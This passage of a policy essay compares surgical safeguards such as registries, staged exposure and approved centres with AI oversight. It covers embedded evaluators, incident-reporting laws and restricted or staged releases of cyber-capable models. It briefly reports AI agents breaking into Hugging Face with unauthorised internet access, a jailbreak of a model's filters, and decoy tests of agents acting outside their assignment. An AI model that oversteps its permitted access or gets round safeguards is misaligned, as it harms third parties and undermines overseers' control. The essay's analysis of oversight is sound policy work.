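Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, is more cautious about treating AI developers as professionals. *AI Malpractice* (2024) explains that courts judge doctors by the customs of their profession because people cannot do without medicine and experts reasonably disagree about how to practise it. AI work does not yet seem as essential to him, and he thinks its experts may agree on standards more readily than ordinary programmers have. If they do, lawmakers could apply those standards directly to companies and would have less need for a self-governing profession.

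Professions also tend to protect their own members. Paterson's colleagues knew of his operation for years before anyone stopped him. Practitioners may use a licensing board to keep out competitors. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court held that the board was not immune from competition law. In AI, a board dominated by the largest developers' engineers could write rules that small companies and open-weight projects could not afford to follow.

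Some members of Congress would punish individuals without creating a profession. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, people who recklessly broke certain rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. The ban resembles striking off a doctor, except that Congress, rather than other engineers, would define the misconduct. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Such penalties could give an engineer a strong reason to refuse an order, but they depend on somebody else having the power to authorise the system.

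### Evaluators inside the company

Some of what a profession provides could come from outsiders who work inside the developer. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun giving researchers from METR access like an employee's. This is better than a week or two with a nearly finished model, because researchers who are there throughout can follow a model's training, read internal incident reports and learn about models the company never intends to release.

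Embedded evaluators usually know more than a hospital committee does, but they lack its power. A supervising surgeon can take over an operation, whereas an embedded evaluator is more like a visiting surgeon who may watch everything but has to ask the host to stop, and whose visit the host can end. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups made this complaint in a September letter to the Senate, arguing that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow. They want audits to be mandatory and models to be examined before internal as well as external deployment.

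Paying evaluators is another difficulty. Lorica notes that banks paid the credit rating agencies that gave top grades to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That rule removes the most direct incentive to favour the developer, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract still has a reason to do so. A levy on all large developers, with a public body assigning the evaluators, would address this better. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that tests products against independent standards and has long experience of how they fail.

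There may also be too few evaluators. Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire people who understand these systems. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, thinks private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. Both could be right. If so, it would be sensible for embedded evaluators to gather the evidence and for officials to decide. Anthropic's June framework would at least make evaluators harder to ignore, by letting them say publicly whether they agreed with a company's safety assessment.

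The events of July 2026 suggest how much this would achieve. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI might have told the managers who decided to resume the tests what one team had seen in May. If the managers had resumed anyway, the evaluator would have needed an official to report to. A duty to report within 72 hours would have been quick enough, since the agents did not start breaking into Hugging Face until 11 July. But the FRONTIER Act requires a verifier to refer a case to the Secretary only if there is an imminent catastrophic risk, and agents with unauthorised internet access would probably not have met that threshold. A lower threshold for pausing a test than for banning a product would have given the evaluator's warning some force, and a pause of a few days would have been a small burden on OpenAI.

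## Registries and incident reports

People deciding whether to allow wider use of an operation or an AI model need to know what happened to those already exposed to it. In surgery, the best record of this is a registry. AI has large public collections of incident reports, and developers store more detail about each use than most hospitals do about each operation, but neither the reports nor the developers' records amount to a registry.

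### Why 40 injuries mean nothing by themselves

Suppose a health ministry receives 40 reports of injuries from the flap repair. If surgeons have done 400 repairs, the operation injures one patient in ten and they should probably stop. If they have done 40,000, it injures one in 1,000, which may be better than mesh. Raw counts can also rank two treatments wrongly. If mesh produces 400 reports from 80,000 operations and the flap produces 40 from 2,000, mesh has ten times as many reports but the flap is four times as dangerous.

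A registry avoids this mistake if surgeons enter every case, including those that go well, if each entry identifies the operator and the version of the procedure or device, and if somebody follows up the patient. Analysts can then divide the number of injuries by the number of cases to get a rate. A gap in any of these can make the rate useless. If surgeons enter 1,000 repairs, lose touch with 200 of the patients and find injuries in 40 of the rest, the true rate could be anywhere from 4 to 24 per cent.

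### The hip implant that a registry caught

In 2003 DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, introduced a metal-on-metal hip implant called the Articular Surface Replacement (ASR). By the end of 2009 Australia's joint replacement registry had recorded 4,406 operations with one form, the ASR XL. de Steiger, Hang and colleagues (2011) found that 9.3 per cent of these hips needed a further operation, called a revision, within five years, compared with 3.4 per cent of other conventional hips. The other form, which preserves more of the thigh bone, had a revision rate of 10.9 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent for similar implants. The registry for England and Wales later found five-year failure rates of 13 and 12 per cent for the two forms, according to *Minimum 5 Year Follow Up of Articular Surface Replacement Acetabular Components* (2018).

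A surgeon working alone would have struggled to notice that ASR XL hips were failing unusually often. Someone who had implanted 20 of them could expect about two revisions in five years, but roughly one in seven surgeons who had implanted 20 ordinary hips would also see at least two. The registry could pool everyone's results because every Australian hospital that replaces joints contributes data. It also compares the operations reported to it with health department records, as *Outcome of primary resurfacing hip replacement* explains, so almost none are missing. A surgeon who replaced a loose hip only had to record the operation, whereas an incident report depends on somebody suspecting the product.

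The warning did not bring prompt action, which shows that a good registry still needs a decision-maker who will act on its findings. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014) describes the delay. The Australian registry first drew attention to the high revision rate in 2007, but the ASR stayed on sale there until the end of 2009 and elsewhere until August 2010. DePuy first responded by advising surgeons to change their technique. In Britain, the registry's 2009 report gave a revision rate of 7.5 per cent at three years, more than twice the accepted limit of about 1 per cent a year, but surgeons kept using the implant. About 93,000 people worldwide had received one by the time of the recall, according to *Living with a recalled implant*.

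Registries can still be worth their cost. *Are joint replacement registries cost-effective?* (Okafor, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Australia's registry produced about ten dollars of benefit for every dollar spent between 1999 and 2022, mostly by preventing revisions. The estimate relies on a simulation of Australia without a registry, and at least one of the researchers works for the registry.

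### Why surgeons hold back

IDEAL's 2019 update recommends registries from the first patient onwards because late registries miss much of what surgeons could learn from each other. If the flap's inventor had recorded in a registry that a narrow flap failed in the sixth patient, a surgeon elsewhere with the same idea could have avoided it. *IDEAL-D* (Sedrakyan, Campbell and colleagues, 2016), which adapts the framework to medical devices, suggests that innovators might eventually have an ethical duty to search such a registry before a first use in humans. Starting a registry early also makes it easier for competing manufacturers to define outcomes the same way, so analysts can combine their data.

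Surgeons have reasons not to take part. The hernia surgeon who reports a bleed creates a document the patient's lawyer can use and gets nothing in return, while a rival who reports nothing appears to have a safer operation. Hirst and colleagues suggest making reporting a legal or professional duty, or having journals refuse to publish unregistered first cases. The journal rule would have little effect on surgeons whose operations failed, since they may not want to publish anyway.

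Both papers also propose legal protection like that given to accident investigations in transport. In the United States, for example, a court hearing a claim for damages may not admit the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the accident, but injured passengers can still sue and prove their case with other evidence. American hospitals already have similar protection for reports they send to patient-safety organisations, though the patient's medical record remains available to the court. Sedrakyan and colleagues expect that protecting reports of harmful devices would require legislation from Congress or the EU.

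### Public incident databases

The best-known public list of AI harms is the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone and covers near misses as well as harm. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*), and added another 148 between May and July 2026 (Atherton, *AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects cases from news in several languages. It lists about 18,100 incidents and hazards, and its monthly count of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026.

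None of these figures shows whether AI is becoming more dangerous. The AI Incident Database's annual count rose by 55 per cent between 2024 and 2025, but if AI use grew by more than that, reported incidents per use fell. The OECD points out that incidents have declined as a share of all AI news, but this measures them against the amount of AI news coverage rather than the amount of AI use. Dates are also uncertain because the AI Incident Database adds some events long after they happened, as Atherton (2025) notes in an earlier roundup.

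The databases have other gaps. Human editors check each entry in the AI Incident Database, which improves its quality, but Stanford HAI finds that its coverage favours English-language media and prominent cases. It is also often impossible to establish which version of a model was involved. In 2025 fraudsters used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to convince fans that they were in a relationship with him, and criminals like these have no reason to reveal which model they used. The scale of a single incident also varies, and can range from harm to one victim to a fault in a product with millions of users.

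These lists are still useful for discovering that a kind of harm exists. A tester who reads about the Jin Dong fraud can check whether a new model will help with similar frauds. The FDA's database of medical device injuries has much the same strength and weakness, and the agency warns against calculating rates from it.

### What the law requires developers to report

Governments have started to require incident reports from developers. The EU's rules cover high-risk systems and, separately, the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

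| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, shortened to 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The same harms. The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | "Without undue delay". The code allows 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other harm |
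| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Broadly the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |

The EU's deadlines for high-risk systems will have little effect before December 2027, when the first postponed duties for those systems begin. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

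Short deadlines help officials respond to an emergency, but the reports don't give a rate of harm, because a developer has to report the bad case but not how many similar uses went well. The deadline also starts only when the developer learns of the harm, perhaps from a newspaper or a lawsuit, and only if someone has connected the harm to the model. Reports under the EU code come closest to registry entries, because developers are asked to identify the model and describe the chain of events.

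The American reporting thresholds exclude most of the information a stage gate would need. Nobody was injured in the Hugging Face break-in, so under California's definition OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fitted the clause on deception. A note-taker that left allergies out of 3 per cent of its drafts would not have to be reported to California unless the harm to patients reached the scale of a catastrophe. Outsiders will also learn little from the reports California does receive, because the state exempts them from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

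### What developers can count

The developer of a hosted model can count every request, which provides the denominator that public databases lack, and usually knows which version answered it. Few surgical records are as complete. The Dutch oesophagus team, for instance, filled in its form for only 18 of 75 operations.

Developers seldom find out what happens after a conversation ends. If someone asks a chatbot about chest pain at midnight and then stops typing, the log looks the same whether the user fell asleep or died. A surgeon sees the patient again, or at least has a name and hospital number to trace them by. Logs are much more useful for finding harm when they record the harmful actions themselves. Anthropic could search its test records for break-ins because the attacks consisted of commands its models had issued.

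A developer may also not know who is using its model. When another company builds the model into a product, the developer may see only that company's requests, and its contracts with some business customers prevent it from keeping them. If the weights are open, the developer can count some downloads but not uses. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that products often combine components from several sources, which makes faults hard to trace after release. It also distinguishes an AI system's users from the people the system is used on. A job applicant rejected by a hiring program may not know the program exists, and so cannot report a mistake.

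### What an AI registry would record

An AI registry would have to join the developer's count of uses to outcomes that somebody else can see. Hirst and colleagues recommend keeping a registry's dataset as small and cheap as possible, and an AI version could manage with a few items for each product and month:

- an identifier for the version
- the deployer, the stated use and the type of user
- the number of uses
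- how many uses somebody followed up, how they were chosen, and how many could not be traced
- the outcomes, in definitions that all developers share
- anything else likely to affect the outcome, such as how ill the patients were

A random sample of uses is enough to estimate a rate, and following up every use would be impossible. Suppose 40 hospitals use the same note-taker, and each checks 200 signed notes a month against recordings of the consultations. If 80 of the 8,000 notes omit an allergy, the rate is 1 per cent, with a margin of about 0.2 points either way. If the next version doubles the rate, a typical hospital will find four omissions instead of two and probably not suspect a problem. Across the registry, the count will rise from 80 to about 160. That increase is very unlikely to be chance, and it will be detectable within a month, while the version is still in use. At ten minutes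 a note, the checks would take each hospital about 33 hours a month.

The registry should also set in advance which results will trigger a review, as Hirst and colleagues advise for surgery. Otherwise a developer could spend two years disputing the figures, as the history of the ASR suggests.

Outcomes are harder to track for users of an open chatbot. Its developer could ask a random sample of people who sought medical advice what they did next, but many would not answer, and those harmed most might be unable to. A registry is therefore most practical where a deployer already follows up the people it serves, as hospitals do. For deliberate misuse, the number of uses is a poor guide to the danger, so investigating each serious case, as transport investigators do, would reveal more than measuring how often misuse occurs.

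### Privacy, trade secrets and liability

Linking a conversation to a medical record could expose both. In the note-taker example, the hospital could do the checking itself and send the registry only totals, so no transcript would leave the hospital. The registry would then be less able to investigate a strange result and would have to ask the hospital to look again. For an open chatbot, researchers could link records only for volunteers, who may differ from other users.

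Developers would object that monthly figures for each product reveal their sales, and that their instructions are trade secrets. Device manufacturers have similar worries about competitors seeing their data, according to Hirst and colleagues, who want registries to be independently supervised. An independent body could keep the number of uses confidential and publish only rates. It could identify a version by a code without printing its instructions. But it would have to name the product, since a warning about an unnamed hip implant would not have helped anyone choose between implants. Developers could pay for the registry without running it. Since 2009, Australian law has let the government recover the costs of the country's registry from the orthopaedic industry.

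Liability is the hardest objection to answer. A developer that joined voluntarily would collect evidence against itself, while a rival that stayed out would seem to have no failures. Compulsory membership for large developers would remove the rival's advantage, and legal protection for reports could make honest reporting less risky. That protection should not cover a developer's original logs or internal messages. Wienroth and colleagues note that evidence presented in the American lawsuits over the ASR raised doubts about whether DePuy had taken its own data seriously. Broad legal protection might have kept that evidence from the jury.

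Protecting the registry's published rates from use in court would also go too far, because an injured person may have no other way to show that a version failed unusually often. The law could instead protect only individual case reports. Developers would probably resist, since the rates could do them the most damage, so a voluntary registry would likely miss the products that most need one.

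## Restricted access and staged exposure

A registry can show how often an operation or a model goes wrong only after the cases have happened, so somebody still has to limit how many people are exposed in the meantime. AI developers already do this in two ways. Restricted access limits who may use a model, by identity or vetting, while staged exposure limits how many people may use it, and the developer raises that limit as evidence comes in. In the invented hernia repair, allowing only surgeons who have done 12 repairs to treat trial patients is restricted access, and increasing the number of patients from three to 30 and then 240 is staged exposure.

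Limiting how many people can use a model and limiting who can use it address different dangers. Having fewer users reduces the harm from bad advice about fevers, but when a model can break into banks' computer systems, who has access matters more than how many people do. Developers often combine the two limits and call the result a gradual rollout, which makes it hard to tell which danger they are trying to reduce.

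### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. Anthropic gave access to the model to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

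Anthropic also said that before a wider release it needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on a Claude Opus model that posed less risk, much as surgeons practise a difficult technique on easier cases. But the announcement included no standard that the safeguards had to meet.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. The new organisations included power, water and healthcare companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were also among them. The number of flaws found is good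 evidence that the model helps defenders, but it doesn't show whether any partner misused the model or how safe it would be to give a larger group access.

In the same announcement, Anthropic said that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for general release and knew of no other developer that had. Seven days later it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Anthropic had made the filters deliberately conservative, so they might also send legitimate security questions to a weaker model. Anthropic had described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise, and it seems to have given up some precision. That may have been a reasonable choice, but without a pass mark nobody outside the company could check whether Fable met the condition for release.

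Within days Amazon, one of the original Glasswing partners, found the jailbreak that led to the government's export controls. The partners had little reason to look for jailbreaks in Mythos Preview, since they already had the abilities a jailbreak would unlock. A two-week preview in which they tried to break Fable's filters might have revealed the problem before the public had the model.

Mythos has stayed restricted through several versions. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into a larger vetting scheme with three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Applicants prove their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain security controls. Individuals can apply only for the Defense Access tier. Anthropic and the US government together review each new organisation for the Specialized Access tier. Approval covers only work on an organisation's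 own code and systems, so a company that wants to test its customers' systems must apply again. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw any approval.

### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Daybreak, with two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, while Daybreak Red offers models trained for security testing. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to help develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

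Vetting customers does not stop a model from acting outside its assignment while an honest customer is using it. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports a test with decoy targets outside the assignment. GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93 per cent of the time without its usual safety instructions, compared with 94.49 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. At GPT-6 Cyber's rate, a customer who ran 1,000 such tasks would have about an even chance of at least one breach. Ordinary tasks probably lead to fewer breaches than a test with decoys, and the safety instructions should help. OpenAI also monitors the model continuously and accepts connections to high-risk tools only from registered network addresses.

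On launch day, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to all approved Red customers and said it would extend GPT-6 Cyber to them over the coming weeks. The larger group therefore starts with the model that has the longer record of use. Staging exposure this way takes little effort when new versions arrive every few months.

### Approved centres for heart valves

Health systems also confine some new procedures to approved centres. In 2012 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, agreed to pay for heart valves inserted through a blood vessel. It paid only if the hospital did enough heart procedures, had surgeons and cardiologists working as a team, and entered every patient in a national registry. Most of the patients were old enough for Medicare, so a hospital that did not qualify could hardly offer the valve.

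AI companies that vet users also check them before they start and can withdraw permission later. But Medicare was looking for skill, because an inexperienced team would injure its own patients. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly need to know whether a customer is honest, because a dishonest one could attack somebody else. Anthropic asks applicants what security work they do, but its listed requirements don't include a minimum number of cases or evidence of good results.

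Medicare's registry also covered every patient. Anthropic normally keeps data from its vetted customers to look for misuse, but it exempts some organisations from data retention. For those customers, Anthropic has much less to examine if something goes wrong.

The biggest difference is who decides. Medicare pays for heart valves but doesn't sell them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose who may buy their own products. The US government, an outside party, helps review individual applicants for Specialized Access, but that review doesn't determine whether the model is ready for ten times as many customers.

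Even so, restricted access transfers well from surgery to AI. It works without a licensed profession, because the developer of a hosted model can refuse a customer as easily as a hospital can refuse a surgeon. It can also be permanent. A rare operation may stay in two or three centres for decades, and Anthropic could keep Mythos from the public indefinitely. A permanent cap on the number of users is harder to justify, so somebody has to decide when to raise it.

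### When a rollout is a stage

A rollout is a stage if its results could change what happens next. Suppose a developer gives a model to 1,000 customers for two weeks and has already promised it to everyone else on day 15. If nothing short of a disaster would change that date, the two weeks are only a delay. To make them a stage, the developer would need a question to answer, a condition for moving on, and someone willing to hold back the wider release if the model failed to meet it. The developer should also publish the result, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the model passed or the two weeks ran out.

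OpenAI tried something like this with GPT-2 in 2019. The model wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news and spam. It published a small version with 124 million weights in February, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied the larger versions. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated text from the largest version only slightly more credible than text from the next largest, at 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

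OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 left a better published record than most later previews have. But each step introduced a different model, so OpenAI had to assume that evidence about a smaller model would hold for a larger one. The staging also limited the size of the model rather than the number of users, since anyone could download each version on the day it appeared. In August two graduate students released their own replication of the largest model, so withholding the original then offered less protection.

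OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, probably under government pressure, and released the model publicly 13 days later, on 9 July. OpenAI evidently did not learn from the preview what the model might do without its usual safeguards, because two days after the release GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

With GPT-6 Astra, the important decision came before the preview. OpenAI asked whether the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, one way a model can reach that level is by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. When early evaluations could not rule out that level, OpenAI scaled up its testing of the safeguards and security controls. After further evaluations, it concluded that Astra had reached the level.

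On 1 September OpenAI still declined to say when most people would get the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later it began the preview and promised wider access within days, so the preview had little chance of changing the plan. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that users complained about the wait and that Altman apologised. OpenAI released Astra's most advanced cyber functions more slowly. It gave them first to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level*.

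Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. It first gave access to selected cybersecurity specialists and planned to add others from the 650 partners in its Fairwind Program, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding* reported that Google was still evaluating its safeguards and wanted feedback from early users. But on the first day, chief executive Sundar Pichai told everyone else to expect "wider availability soon", in a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's new AI model*. After two weeks, Google opened the model to all paying developers and businesses, according to UA.News' *Google opens access to Gemini 4 Carbon and unveils agent swarm feature*.

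| Release | Model and users | Cap | Stated question | Condition for moving on | Published result | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | A larger model each time, open to anyone | None on users | Will people misuse it? | No fixed condition | Yes, on misuse and credibility | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | One model, vetted organisations | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Can safeguards block its dangerous outputs? | Robust safeguards, with no pass mark | Flaws found, but not whether safeguards were ready | Anthropic |
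| GPT-5.6 Sol | One model, selected users | Limited preview for 13 days | None public | None public | None apparent | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | One model, selected organisations | Limited preview, planned to last days | Is it Critical, and do the safeguards hold? | Met before the preview began | Tests from before the preview | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | One model, security specialists | Select group for two weeks | Do the safeguards work? | None public | None apparent | Google |
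| GPT-6 Cyber | One model, vetted Red customers | Selected customers, then all | Does it stay within bounds? | None public | Tests from before the launch | OpenAI |

Mythos Preview comes closest to a stage, because Anthropic named a condition for public release and withheld the model from the public while working to meet it. GPT-2's release was partly staged, with good evidence but no cap on users. The previews of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon look like delays, although Astra had passed a real gate beforehand. GPT-6 Cyber has restricted access, but the plan to extend it to all Red customers was announced in advance and did not depend on results.

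This judgement relies on what the companies have published. They may have had private conditions, and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can refuse to release a model without having published a limit. In every case, though, the developer decided whether its own product could go further.

The Glasswing partners repaired flaws while few people had the model, and this delay would have helped them even if Anthropic had set the release date in advance. How much a delay helps depends on how fast the partners can work. Anthropic now considers checking and repairing flaws the bottleneck, rather than finding them, so two weeks is a short head start for a company with hundreds of repairs to make.

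Google could have turned Carbon's two weeks into a stage without making them longer. It could have tested whether the filters stopped attackers without blocking too much legitimate work. If each of the 650 Fairwind partners had reported on 20 legitimate tasks, Google would have had 13,000 results. If 2 per cent of those tasks had been wrongly blocked, the margin of error on that rate would have been roughly a quarter of a percentage point. Hired attackers could have tried to break the filters during the same fortnight. Google could have announced in advance that it would extend the preview if the attackers succeeded or if the filters blocked more than 3 per cent of legitimate tasks. It could also have let an outside evaluator confirm the results.

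### What 76 experts thought of staged deployment

The best evidence on how specialists view staging is a survey by Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They invited 303 experts to judge 27 measures that developers could take, and 76 completed the questionnaire. The respondents' fields included AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons and discrimination. They rated, on a five-point scale, whether each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and harmful bias. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

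The survey described staged deployment as starting with few applications and users, then widening access as rigorous monitoring increases confidence in the model's safety. In written comments, multiple experts agreed that this could reveal unforeseen risks while they were still small and give developers time to adapt their safeguards. At least 91 per cent of respondents considered every measure on the list, including staged deployment, technically feasible.

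But Uuk and colleagues do not include staging among the eight measures they recommend as priorities. They do recommend independent audits before release. The share of respondents who agreed that these audits would work ranged from 62 to 87 per cent, depending on the risk, and almost two-thirds included them in the ten measures they chose. Identity checks on customers, which restricted access relies on, raised the most doubts about feasibility, though only 9 per cent of respondents considered them infeasible.

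The experts also named limits to staging:

- Some risks may appear only with more users or more varied ones.
- People planning serious misuse can wait for the full release.
- Staging does not apply to models whose weights are already public.
- Limiting early access can create inequality.
- Developers may find it hard to define the stages.
- A stage that misses a major risk can give false assurance.

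The survey measured opinions about staging, not its results. Only 8 per cent of respondents worked in industry, compared with 17 per cent of those invited, so probably few respondents had run a release. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI. More importantly, respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that developers carried it out properly and that a capable regulator supervised them. None of the rollouts in the table met all three assumptions, so the survey does not show that respondents would support a voluntary two-week preview.

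### Harm at scale and attackers who wait

Some effects of a model depend on how many people use it. If one job applicant in 100 uses a model to write a covering letter, employers will hardly notice. If every applicant does, employers may no longer be able to judge from the letters who can write. A developer that released the model to 1 per cent of users, scattered across the country, would not see this effect, however carefully it studied those users.

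A developer could reveal some of these effects by first releasing the model to everyone in one city instead of 1 per cent of people everywhere. Employers there would then receive letters written with it from most applicants. Vaccine researchers sometimes vaccinate whole villages in a similar way, to find out whether the vaccine also protects the neighbours of those who get it. A city-wide release won't reveal effects on a national election or a world market, so monitoring has to continue after the last stage. IDEAL has a long-term stage for a similar reason, and surgeons don't treat rare late complications as an argument against earlier trials.

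The objection about attackers who wait is harder to answer. A fraudster has no reason to misuse a model during a closely monitored preview if the same model will be public two weeks later. A preview without misuse is therefore poor evidence that the public release will be safe. Vetting weakens this evidence further, because it excludes the people whose behaviour the developer most needs to predict.

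Developers can hire people to act as attackers instead, and use the waiting period to improve the safeguards that real attackers will face. If the danger remains too great, they should restrict access to the dangerous ability instead of releasing it in stages. A criminal can wait out a two-week preview, but a rule that limits the model's most dangerous functions to vetted users can last as long as those functions remain dangerous. The criminal would then have to get through vetting by deception or steal a vetted customer's account, which is why Anthropic requires extra security on those accounts.

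### Who gets in first

Organisations that don't get early access lose something valuable. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. About 200 organisations had access after the June expansion, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need advanced cyber tools. A small hospital without access faces the same attackers as a large bank with access. Anthropic also considers the legal environment an organisation works in, so it may refuse some defenders because of the country they live in.

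The developers have tried to reduce this inequality with money. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use through Glasswing. It later set up a $35 million fund of credits for groups that help secure open-source software, which it describes in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Repairs to widely used software also protect people without access to the model. If a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in a web browser, the small hospital benefits when it installs the update.

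Money doesn't remove the suspicion of commercial favour. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were all among Glasswing's first partners, and all had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. They also maintain much of the software that everyone else depends on, so an independent committee might well have picked them too. But Anthropic made the choice, and a rival security company it turned away would have had nowhere to appeal. Approved hospitals also take business from hospitals without approval, but the maker of a heart valve does not decide which hospitals Medicare will pay.

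Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this kind of work. Such a body could publish its criteria, hear appeals and use a lottery when there are more suitable applicants than places. A lottery would also produce better evidence of the model's effect. If 400 hospitals qualified for 200 places, researchers could compare how many serious flaws the hospitals with and without the model repaired over the next three months. Because chance would have decided which hospitals got the model, a large difference would probably be due to the model rather than to better security teams.

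### Open weights

Every limit in the table except GPT-2's relies on the developer keeping the weights on computers it or its partners control. If another company publishes equally capable weights, criminals can download those instead. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, a period that began in December, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by about three months on average, although the lag in cyberattack skills may differ.

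A gate can still help under these estimates, but its effect is limited. Suppose an open-weight model with similar skills appears nine months after a restricted one. The restriction can delay attackers by at most nine months, so extending it to two years wouldn't delay them further. But attackers can't use the open-weight model to exploit flaws that defenders fixed during those nine months, at least on computers with the updates installed.

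The restriction does more harm as open-weight models catch up. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report in which some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue already put them at a disadvantage, because attackers use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. When a freely available model can do everything the restricted one can, the restriction mainly hinders honest users. A developer could state in advance that it will relax its limits at that point, so that outsiders could check whether the condition for moving on has been met.

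A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can still stage exposure first. The definition in the survey by Uuk and colleagues requires a staged release through an API before a powerful model becomes open source. Such a release would show how people use the model and where it makes mistakes. It would reveal much less about the developer's safeguards, because people who download the weights can remove them. Before publication, testers would therefore need to remove the safeguards themselves and train the model further on dangerous tasks.

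Publishing the weights would be the last decision the developer could make about that version. A hospital can order surgeons to stop performing an operation, but nobody can enforce such an order on people running a downloaded model at home. A note-taking model might need only a few months of hosted use before publication, and researchers and small companies would still get the benefits of open weights afterwards. The developer of a model that can break into well-defended systems should keep the weights private until tests show that releasing them would add little to what attackers can already do.

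## What the comparison supports in a negligence claim

Even if nobody stops a release in advance, a court may have to judge it if someone harmed by the model sues the developer. The claimant could point to surgery, where new procedures start with a few patients, and argue that a careful company would also have started with a few users.

### Duty, breach and causation

In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty to take reasonable care, that it took less care than a reasonable developer would have (breach), and that the harm would not have happened without that breach (causation). The harm must also be of a kind the developer could have foreseen.

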